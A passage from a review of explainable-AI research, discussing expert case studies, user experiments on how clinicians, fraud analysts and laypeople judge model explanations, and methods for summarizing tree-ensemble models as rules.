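Next, the two experts examined the 20 rules with the highest anomaly scores. The most anomalous rule approved young, single, unemployed people with modest incomes. It was based on one applicant, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience. The manager changed the applicant's label to "rejected" as well. That may have been the right decision, but it did not correct the age or the work history, one of which was probably wrong.

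The second rule approved people with some debt, a low credit score and a driving licence. Most of the applicants it covered also had some income and no previous default, and 98% of all applicants with both had been approved. The manager concluded that the association was spurious, because the rule's conditions merely happened to accompany the real reasons for approval.

Altogether, the experts attributed 2 of the 20 rules to wrong labels and 16 to spurious associations. To weaken these associations, the data scientist generated more training cases, such as applicants who met a rule's conditions but deserved rejection. The manager checked that these cases were realistic. Accuracy rose again, to 88.6%.

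The improvement is less certain than the scores suggest. The original data left only about 170 real applicants for testing, so the data scientist added artificial ones to reach 500 and labelled them with the manager. Roughly two thirds of the test answers came from the same two people who had corrected the training data. A model trained to match their judgement would score higher on this test even if their judgement was poor. The original labels aren't an independent check either, because they record whether a lender approved someone, not whether that person repaid. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether adding the same number of new cases without inspecting any rules would have helped as much.

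In the case study, 18 of the 20 most anomalous rules had an identifiable fault. This gives the data scientist reason to reconsider what he said during the design stage, that understanding the common rules would be enough for him to trust the model's predictions without examining every application.

In a second case, a junior trader examined a boosted model with 81,000 rules. It predicted whether the price of a US share would rise, fall or stay stable over the next seven days. He found a rule that predicted rises for bank shares when the other indicators pointed to stability. Banks had grown during the training period, from April 2020 to April 2023, but the pattern was absent from the later test months. Removing the industry from the inputs raised accuracy on bank shares from 48.9% to 51.2%. He also objected to rules that treated large past price swings as a sign of a coming rise, since a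 swing can go either way. After he added and removed indicators, overall accuracy had risen from 56.3% to 59.2%.

The trader's objections were sound, but he apparently knew the model's results for the test months when he chose some of the changes, so part of the gain may be specific to those months. He was also pleased by a simulation in which the model's picks earned an excess return of 48.7% over three months, but one such period is weak evidence of how the model would perform in future.

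### Fraud explanations that disagreed

Fraud investigators have less to check an explanation against. Achmea, the Dutch insurer that Collaris and colleagues studied, trained its model on about 40,000 sick-leave policies, of which only 129 were labelled "fraud". The company estimates that up to 5% of its policies involve fraud, which would mean as many as 2,000 cases in the data, nearly all of them labelled as honest. The model would then mainly have learned to recognise the kinds of fraud that investigators had already caught.

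The model contained 1.3 million decisions, and its estimated error rate was 27.7%. Investigators received only a score for each policy and had to work out for themselves what might be suspicious. Collaris and colleagues built two dashboards for them, using three explanation methods:

- Feature contributions are attributions calculated from the policy's paths through the trees.
- Partial dependence varies one input, keeps the rest of the policy fixed and plots the resulting score.
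- Local rules come from the policy's own decision paths, after the software has removed conditions that make little difference to similar policies.

The three methods each ranked different inputs as the most important. All three rankings may have been right, because the methods measure different things. The partial dependence curves, for instance, were almost flat because the model relied on many inputs in combination, and no single input had much effect on its own. But an investigator who wants to know why a policy looks suspicious has no basis for choosing among the three answers.

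Collaris and colleagues showed the results to five fraud experts, who were very positive and preferred the dashboard with rules. The experts did not question the explanations, "even when provoked". The insurer's data science teams reacted the same way, so a lack of technical training can't be the only reason. The fraud experts also interpreted the explanations as causes of fraud, although the model was based only on correlations.

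Some of the explanations had little to do with fraud. The insurer's data used placeholders such as 9999 for missing values, and these distorted the thresholds in the model. One possible condition for fraud was a sickness lasting less than 50 years. Every real sickness meets this condition, so it only separates policies with a recorded duration from those without one.

The fraud experts missed problems, perhaps partly because their task differed from that of the bank manager and the hospital team, who found many. The manager and the hospital team were looking for faults, and could open the records behind a suspicious reason and see how those cases had ended. The fraud experts were judging whether a dashboard would help them with individual policies. The evidence from Achmea is also informal. Collaris and colleagues write that the dashboards dramatically speed up the search for fraud, but they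 report no timings, and five people at one company are too few to show how common such trust is.

### Skin-lesion classifiers and dermatologists' criteria

Doctors have published criteria for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used those criteria to audit five image classifiers, including two smartphone apps. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

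DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to alter a photograph until the classifier changed its output, because a photograph has no ready-made inputs like "years in job" that a standard list of reasons could use. Each photograph yielded a pair of images, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which image was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words. Each pair explained one decision, and counting the differences over thousands of images showed how each classifier behaved in general.

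| Feature | Dermatologists | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Suggests melanoma | Same, except one classifier on magnified images |
| Irregular pigment network | Suggests melanoma | Same for three classifiers on magnified images |
| More colours in the lesion | Suggests melanoma | Usually the same |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Suggests melanoma | Same for some classifiers |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Not in diagnostic guidelines | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
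| Hair on nearby skin | No established use | Usually benign on magnified images, sometimes malignant on ordinary ones |
| Pinker image | No established use | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |

The exception in the first row was a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs. In magnified images, it treated darker color as a sign that a lesion was harmless.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested one of the suspicious features, colour, by changing it in all 20,260 magnified images and running the classifiers again. One classifier rated pinker images as more benign and another rated them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This is good evidence of faithfulness, but only for colour, because no existing technique can reliably change most of the other features one at a time.

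A feature outside the guidelines can still be useful. Brown spots, for example, can indicate past sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma. But the colour of a photograph depends on the lighting and the camera. Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier could also learn to connect hair with melanoma if many of the melanomas in its training images happened to be on hairy skin.

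The app that agreed best with the dermatologists was not the most accurate classifier. In one case, it classified a harmless lesion as malignant because of dark colouring and an irregular pigment network. This explanation met the clinical criteria. The dermatologists among the authors found the lesion worrying for the same reasons and would have taken a biopsy.

Darker skin around the lesion made all five classifiers more likely to predict "malignant". The audit can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of poor lighting, but either could lead to more false alarms for people with dark skin. DeGrave and colleagues also acknowledge that dermatologists can report only differences they can notice and describe, so a classifier may use other patterns that the audit missed.

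### What experts want to know, and when

In all these cases, researchers chose which explanations the experts would see. Interviews and workplace observation give a better idea of what experts would choose for themselves. In *Hello AI*, Winter and Wilcox (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI assistant's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for single predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the assistant's strengths and weaknesses, its medical point of view and what its developers had designed it to do well. They compared this to knowing a colleague's standards before asking for a second opinion.

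A pathologist might want to know who labelled the training images, or whether the assistant tends to grade cancers too severely. These are general facts about a model, not model-wide rules of the kind a rule matrix displays. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, describe how hard it was to supply such information. The pathologists asked how the assistant handled particular difficulties, such as crushed tissue. The developers couldn't say, because nobody had labelled the images for those difficulties. They later collected some of these labels, mainly to improve the model, and could then answer the question.

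Accuracy figures alone didn't help the pathologists decide when to rely on the assistant. They found it more useful to compare its typical mistakes with their own. Pathologists tend to grade too high when they are unsure whether a cancer belongs in grade group 1 or 2. The training material for a study with 20 pathologists therefore advised them to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully when it placed such a cancer in group 1. Participants rated this advice the most useful part of the material. The assistant also improved their grading, although the study did not separate its effect from that of the training material.

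In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county. The screeners decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, and teams spend five to ten minutes on each case. A model gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. When the researchers watched three teams use the score without any explanation, the teams tended to ignore it if it conflicted with their own view.

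Zytek and colleagues then designed several displays, and 13 screeners tried four of them in 73 case analyses.

| Display | Share of analyses in which screeners called it helpful |
|---|---|
| Factors that raised or lowered this case's score | 91.8% |
| What past cases with a given score looked like | 20.5% |
| How the score changes if a factor changes | 16.4% |
| Importance of each factor to the model in general | 0% |

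Timing may largely explain the difference between the two professions. The pathologists were describing what they wanted to know before using an assistant, while the screeners were deciding about a child. The screeners had said earlier that the display of general importance could be useful for training. They also thought that changing factors to see the effect would suit supervisors who review decisions afterwards. The study left out a fifth display, of similar past cases, because the screeners feared that it would bias their decisions. County officials suggested using it later to investigate unusual scores. If this is typical, checks of whether a reason is representative belong in training and review, since people with a few minutes per case are unlikely to make them.

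Even the popular display did not lead the screeners to correct the model's logic. They usually dismissed scores they disagreed with. When Zytek and colleagues asked what had affected their trust, the most common answer, given ten times, was that the score matched the screener's intuition. Only three answers mentioned the explanation. One participant did object to a reason in the display, unable to believe that two parents' missing dates of birth lowered the risk. Missing data had been listed as a reason here too, as it had at the hospital and the insurer.

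The results concern what people found helpful, not whether they made better decisions. The case descriptions came from real reports, but the factors were artificial to protect privacy, and some screeners noticed that the descriptions and factors didn't match. The mismatch may have made it harder to judge the model's reasons.

Experts also disagree about the best form for an explanation. The fraud experts at Achmea liked rules, but Krause and colleagues found in their hospital project that trees and rules were often too complicated. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (2025), Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues compared three formats for explanations from a 301-rule model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Thirty volunteers, some AI experts and others from fields such as health care, rated the same four explanations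 in each format. They found the original rules less understandable and less useful than a ranked list of factors or a radar chart. The AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from the others'.

Body mass index and the number of affected lymph nodes were among the factors that appeared most important across all 301 rules, which fits clinical knowledge. The score used to rank factors is meant to be higher for those that appear in more of the rules that apply to a patient, but the published formula can do the opposite. If seven rules of equal length and coverage apply and a factor appears in *s* of them, at most once in each, its score falls as *s* × log(7/*s*) rises. This quantity is 1.95 for a factor in one rule and 2.24 for a factor in four, so the factor in one rule ranks higher. A ranked list can therefore misrepresent the rules even when it is easier to read than they are, and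 ratings of its clarity won't reveal the problem.

### Field studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added more new settings than large studies. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, mentions a study in which domain experts prioritized global surrogates, simpler models that imitate the whole original model, while machine-learning experts focused on how the model had been built. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) draws on 20 interviews, held from April to November 2025, about people's work with AI and the tasks where explanations mattered most to them.

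*XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool that its developers tested with three experts in explanation methods or meteorology, one of whom regularly works with weather prediction data. The experts first had to show that they could read the display, and later rated how well it helped them understand the model and avoid trusting it too much. The developers plan longer case studies with domain experts next. Unlike a single session, these could show whether people keep checking explanations once a tool is part of their routine.

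Explanations are in routine use in at least one setting. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for detecting money mules, people who move stolen money through their accounts. A language model uses the feature attributions for a flagged case to write a plain-language explanation for analysts without technical training. It also receives the median and 90th percentile of each input across all cases, so its explanation can indicate whether a value is unusual. Most explanations of single decisions lack this context.

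However, the instructions tell the language model to act as a financial crime analyst and find suspicious patterns that explain the score, so it may add a familiar story about money laundering to attributions that don't support one. An analyst who finds the text convincing would need to compare it with the attributions to know whether the story came from the detection model or the language model.

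## Controlled experiments on how people judge explanations

The investigators at Achmea trusted their explanations, while the bank manager questioned his. This difference could come from the explanations, the task or the people. A controlled experiment can separate these influences by giving similar people the same task with different explanations, or with none. Few such experiments have involved domain experts. Of the 41 papers reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), only twelve had tested a system on the experts who would use it.

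### Generalising from single cases

People often think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of single decisions create the same illusion about a model.

None of the participants took part as domain experts. Forty people from a university mailing list worked with a moderator on a video call, and 107 online workers with at least an undergraduate degree worked alone. Everyone played a private lender on a fictional loan platform. A random forest of 100 trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven inputs, and a spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time. Cells were red if their values raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it, according to Shapley values. Participants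 could load other requests or enter an invented applicant to see the model's prediction.

They rated their own understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages. The table gives the averages.

| Stage | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
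| After answering eight test questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their test results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the explanations. The groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight. Guessing would have produced 1.86, so participants had learned enough to answer about one more question correctly than they would have by chance.

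The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and the explanations added only 0.42, so they were not the main source of the overconfidence. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped people predict the model's decisions.

Six participants thought aloud while they worked, which showed some of where they went wrong. All of them noticed that inputs affected one another, but they often misjudged how much. One remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but missed that another input also mattered. A loan officer who remembers only "employment under two years" from the invented refusal would make the same mistake, because instalments mattered too. Some participants assumed that an input always pushed the prediction in one direction, and called the model illogical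 when it didn't. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people understood the individual explanations but struggled to judge how representative they were.

If people generalise badly from one case at a time, it might help to show them many cases at once. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018) tested this in *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, with 100 participants and two models that predicted whether a house would have a high or low price. One model was trained on biased data and, for example, predicted lower prices for some larger houses than for smaller ones. It was also the more accurate model, at 88% against 82%.

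Four groups of 25 participants saw the houses either one by one in a table or grouped in histograms, with or without explanations. Those who saw grouped explanations detected the bias significantly more often than those who saw explanations one at a time. But people who saw a table without explanations did about as well as people with histograms, and Krause and colleagues concluded that single explanations may even make detection worse. The evidence is preliminary, since the significant differences had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05 and the team made several comparisons. They did not test experts, but asked whether experts would respond differently.

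A quarter of the participants who found the bias did not change their minds about which model to trust. One reasoned that the data was more trustworthy than their own common sense. People can detect that a reason is wrong without acting on it, so an experiment that measures only one of these steps can miss a failure in the other.

Explanations of single predictions can also change what people believe about the subject. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, found that people who saw LIME explanations changed how much weight they gave different pieces of information. They adjusted their beliefs unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. A loan officer who already distrusts people in new jobs might take the invented explanation as proof that they are bad risks.

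### Explaining one case or the whole model

A model-wide explanation might have served these participants better, depending partly on the fault they needed to find. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked more than 160 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to judge how fair a model was. The workers, who were not domain experts, saw one of four styles of automatically generated explanation. The model could be unfair as a whole because of biased training data, or it could treat some kinds of cases less fairly than others.

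A different style of explanation was more effective at exposing each of the two problems, and people's reactions also depended on opinions they already held. The invented lender's model shows why one explanation may not be enough. A model-wide rule reveals the lower instalment limit for everyone in a new job, but an officer might need to compare two similar applicants to notice how harshly the rule treats people near the two-year mark. With instalments at 28% of income, someone with 23 months in the job is refused and someone with 25 months is approved.

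Experiments that add a model-wide explanation to a single-case one have had mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche found that the addition helped people understand the model and avoid trusting it too much in some experiments, but only added work in others. They suggest that the type of data explains the difference. People can often check a prediction about text or images against the original material, but the link between inputs and outcome isn't obvious in a table of numbers. Model-wide explanations would then be more useful for tabular data, which includes most loan data.

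The suggestion is plausible, but the survey offers little support for it. Ziadeh and Knoche cite two experiments that found no benefit and say that both used text or images, but their table classifies one of them as using structured data. They also cite another experiment once for finding no effect and once for finding several benefits.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Prinster and colleagues directly compared single-case and model-wide explanations. Doctors examined X-rays with help from AI, and those who saw the features behind a particular prediction were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, than those who saw typical examples of what the model looks for. The explanations differed in format as well as scope, so the result doesn't show that every single-case explanation is better than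 every model-wide one. The doctors were mostly unaware that the explanations had influenced them.

Incomplete model-wide rules have even raised people's trust in models that they would otherwise have rejected.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

The choice of comparison can decide whether an explanation appears to help. In an early experiment, five anaesthetists looked for signs of dangerously low blood oxygen in records of past operations. They did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with neither. But *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody tested the anaesthetists with the predictions alone, so the predictions could account for the whole improvement.

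*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) included that missing condition. Three professional fraud analysts decided whether to accept or reject real online purchases. They saw the purchase details alone, the details with the model's risk score, or the details with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which scores inputs along a case's decision paths.

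The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the purchase details. Adding the model's score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy. The explanations therefore look helpful for a company that already shows its analysts a score, but a company deciding whether to introduce a model would care more that analysts were less accurate with the score and explanations than with neither.

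Even the benefit over the score alone didn't appear in a more realistic experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts and changed several things:

- 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the company's real work, instead of half.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague.
- Each condition had 500 decisions instead of 200 or 300.
- Two new conditions showed random or irrelevant explanations, to test whether any explanation at all would have the same effect.
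- The main measure was money instead of accuracy.

The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Let *v* be the value of a purchase. Wrongly blocking a legitimate one costs (β + δλ)*v*, where β is the chance of losing the sale, δ is the chance of losing the customer and λ is the customer's future value as a multiple of *v*. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs α*v*, where α covers the refund, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The formula is

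regret = (cost of all wrong decisions) / (sum of (1 + λ)*v* over all legitimate purchases).

Suppose β = 0.5, δ = 0.2, λ = 1 and α = 2, and the legitimate purchases add up to $10,000. The possible revenue, including future business, is then $20,000. An analyst who blocks one legitimate purchase of $1,000 loses $700, a regret of 3.5%. A second analyst who approves one fraudulent purchase of $100 loses $200, a regret of 1%. Their accuracy is the same because each made one mistake.

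With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods improved the analysts' decisions. Because they changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which change made the earlier benefit disappear. It also tested only a few people, and the number of decisions they made doesn't make up for that.

The purchases were also unusual. The company automatically approves most purchases with a risk score below 500 out of 1,000 and rejects most of those above 617, so analysts mainly see the cases in between. Explanations of these scores give reasons for uncertain predictions. The result may not apply to confident refusals, where a single wrong reason would be easier to notice.

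### Clinicians and a biased model

The fraud experiments tested whether explanations improve decisions in general. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help experts catch a faulty model. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states.

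The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI advice. For another six, they saw predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

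Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be zero. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

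Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. For one patient without pneumonia, the explanation highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Any of them could have seen that bones are the wrong place to look for it, so the conformity check failed even though it required no knowledge of machine learning.

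The clinicians may not have known that they needed to check. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. The clinicians also had to work out what the highlighting in the explanations meant. The sentence "predicted pneumonia because the patient is over 80" would have identified the fault, whereas highlighted bones only suggest that something is odd. The researchers suggested that text might work better.

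### Trust in unfaithful explanations

Medical knowledge is enough to reject the bone explanation, but not to check an explanation's faithfulness. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested how people weigh faithfulness against agreement with what they already know. The participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, imagined advising an organisation on whether to use an image classifier.

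There were three tasks, and the researchers controlled who had the relevant knowledge.

| Task | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female monarch butterfly | Received teaching | No teaching |
| Monarch or viceroy butterfly | Received teaching | Received teaching |
| Pneumonia or collapsed lung on an X-ray | No teaching | Knew from medical training |

Each task showed four images, supposedly classified by four different models, all with an accuracy of 97%. The explanation for each image highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of it and came with a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. This score is the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation's simple model gives about the same output as the real one. The researchers made up the scores, which were either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. Participants then recommended or rejected each model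 on a five-point scale.

People who knew the subject trusted a model more if the highlighted area made sense. Those who didn't tended to follow the faithfulness score, although not all of those differences were significant. The students who had learned to tell male and female butterflies apart responded like the doctors looking at X-rays, so subject knowledge explains the pattern better than anything particular to doctors.

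The experts' reaction is worrying because it suggests that a plausible explanation can win their trust despite a very low score. The result doesn't show that laypeople are better at detecting unfaithful explanations, because they could see this from the score, which most real tools don't display. The researchers also kept only the laypeople who had classified all four images incorrectly. Someone guessing between two answers has a 1 in 16 chance of doing that, so this group may have been very small, or have included people with a consistent misconception.

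### Expert experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments increasingly test written explanations from language models. The largest described here is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 US radiologists each received 20 real cases, with scans and a short description, and typed a diagnosis for each. A control group worked alone, and three other groups received advice from GPT-4, which is now an old model.

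| Advice | First diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over control (percentage points) | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

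The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support this, since both groups followed wrong advice about equally often. Both groups that saw one diagnosis were much less likely to follow wrong advice than the group that saw five, so radiologists did not scrutinize the advice more when they were given more reasons.

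Some of the advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 also got one more diagnosis out of 20 right when asked for step-by-step reasoning. The advantage remained when the researchers controlled for whether the advice was right. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this left out cases where the advice could have made more difference. It also fell short of the 5% significance level when they controlled for the radiologists' experience and background.

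An explanation's medical correctness had only a limited effect on whether the radiologists followed the advice. Nobody measured whether the explanations faithfully described how GPT-4 had reached its answers.

A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment that included the comparison missing from the anaesthetists' study. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding highlighted images as explanations raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that was not significant. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown a gain of 6.0 points for "explainable AI", although 5.2 of those points came from the predictions. The reviewers considered only eight of the studies they reviewed, or 15.7%, to have a low risk of bias.

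*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) gives weak evidence that explanations could make clinicians more cautious when a prediction is wrong. It compared predictions of genetic syndromes from photographs, shown with or without explanations. Participants' confidence fell by 0.154 after a wrong prediction with an explanation and by 0.056 after one without. After correct predictions, confidence rose more with an explanation. The uncertainty around these averages is large, and wrong predictions still misled some participants in both groups.

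### Why the results differ

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overruling it when it is right. An explanation that only makes people trust the model more reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Its effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right in the experiment.

Suppose a loan officer gets 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, and accepts 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. If 80 recommendations are right, the officer decides 68 cases correctly, 64 by accepting good advice and 4 by overruling bad advice. Adding a convincing explanation raises both acceptance rates to 90%. The officer is no better at telling good advice from bad, but the number of correct decisions rises to 74. If only 20 recommendations are right, the same explanation lowers the number of correct decisions from 32 to 26.

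*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily improving their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

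*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) notes that novices tend to over-rely on AI because they notice fewer errors, while experts may under-rely on it. In studies of AI as a second opinion, Cabitza and colleagues (2026) found that ignoring good advice was the more common and more serious failure. An explanation that increases trust could therefore help where people ignore good advice and do harm where they over-rely on the AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes experiments in which Xu and colleagues tested explanations of skin diagnoses on laypeople and primary care physicians. The laypeople became more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

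People's motivation may also matter. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, but they list one of them twice. Four other studies found none. Many of the studies that found it used online workers, who gain by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. Experts doing realistic tasks showed much weaker signs of it, or none. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians are an important exception. They were judging the kind of patient they treat at work, and a biased model still reduced their accuracy by 11 points.

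The task also determines how much effort a check takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people rely less on wrong advice when an explanation makes checking it more worthwhile than accepting it blindly. For a loan officer, this favours quick checks for conformity over slower checks for representativeness.

In some tasks, people may need help with the evidence more than an explanation of the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment based on matching scientific papers to suitable reviewers. Participants stood in for the experts who normally do this. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, but the group made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. Highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the two documents without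 explaining the model, led to better decisions than either.

In some experiments, including Chromik and colleagues' test, people predict a model's output instead of making a real decision. Volunteers in the VisRuler study answered questions about the display. Buçinca and colleagues found that neither people's success at predicting a model's output nor their ratings of the explanations indicated how well the explanations would help people with an actual task.

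Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, and that using it to check an existing opinion can lead to more accurate decisions. Most of the studies they reviewed showed the recommendation first. A lender could have officers record a provisional decision before they see the model's output. That would take longer, and the designs that have helped by making people think first have also made tools less pleasant to use.

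## How few rules can reproduce a model's decisions

Four rules reproduce all 1,000 of the invented lender's decisions. The third rule refuses people in new jobs whose instalments exceed 20% of income. Without it, the other three still match the model's output for 910 applicants. Those three are the lender's written policy, so a summary with 91% fidelity can omit the only way in which the model departs from that policy.

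Several methods select or construct a small set of rules to stand in for a model that has thousands of them, and researchers count how often the two give the same output. This avoids the difficulties of experiments on people, but it can't show whether anyone would understand the rules.

### Building a summary from single explanations

LIME makes altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simpler model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to that case. The simpler model describes the original model only near that case. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 and also proposed SP-LIME, which chooses a few cases whose explanations together cover the inputs that matter most.

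SP-LIME first rates each input's importance across all the explanations. It then picks cases one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds new inputs with the highest total importance. Suppose two refusals depend on employment and a third on a recent default. With room for two cases, SP-LIME picks the third and one of the first two.

SP-LIME counts an input as covered as soon as one chosen explanation uses it. If an officer has already seen one case that depended on instalments and another that depended on employment, a case where the two combine to produce a lower limit adds nothing to the score. SP-LIME could therefore leave out the refusal that conflicts with the lender's policy.

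In Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced LIME's weights with rules. A rule's coverage is the share of cases it applies to, and its precision is the share of those cases that get the stated output from the model. The invented lender's rule "employment under two years, reject" has a precision of 75%. If the user asks for at least 90%, Anchors has to add a condition, such as the one about instalments, so the rule covers fewer applicants. Anchors estimates precision from artificial cases, so its figure may differ from one based on the lender's records.

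An officer can see which cases such a rule covers, but describing a whole model can take many rules. Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, explained boosted models on 20 public datasets. Anchors produced between 9 and 842 different rules per dataset, and more than 100 on half of them. Their own method, CEGA, looks for recurring combinations in the explanations of single decisions. It needed only 3 to 20 rules per dataset, and its fidelity did not differ significantly from that of Anchors. On a German loan dataset, 39 Anchors rules matched the model in 78% of cases, and six CEGA rules matched it in 79%. GLocalX, an earlier method for merging rules, matched it in 43% of cases with 25 rules.

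CEGA's rules state the model's output first and the conditions second, as in "if rejected, then employment under two years". Of the invented lender's 310 rejections, 150 involve employment under two years, so this rule holds 48% of the time. The ordinary version, "if employment is under two years, then rejected", holds 75% of the time. An officer who wants to predict a decision needs the 75% figure and could easily mistake the 48% figure for it.

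The fidelity figures also depend on how the rules are combined. Several rules can apply to one case and point to different outputs, so Alkhatib and colleagues combined them with naive Bayes, a statistical method. Someone reading the six rules for the loan data wouldn't do that calculation and might predict the model's decisions less well.

Still, a short list of rules can expose a widespread problem. One of CEGA's top rules for the German data associates good credit with being a single man, which a lender would want to investigate. Rare problems are less likely to appear, because CEGA searches for combinations that recur. CFIRE, which Müller and colleagues (2025) designed to merge explanations into a compact set of rules for every possible output, has the same limitation because it also builds its rules from frequent combinations.

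### Selecting from the forest's own paths

Other methods start from the paths already in a random forest. *BELLATREX* (2022) presents one that shortens the explanation of a single case. It selects the trees whose outputs for the case are closest to the forest's, groups their paths by similarity and keeps one path from each group. An officer then sees a few distinct reasons instead of hundreds of near-duplicates. However, the selection tends to exclude trees that disagree with the forest. For the refused applicant, the officer would probably see Trees A and B but not Tree C, which voted to approve.

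Across 89 datasets, Bellatrex often predicted about as well as the full forest, and it did better in two of the five kinds of prediction task. This is a mixed result for an explanation method, because paths that predict better than the forest must sometimes give different predictions from it.

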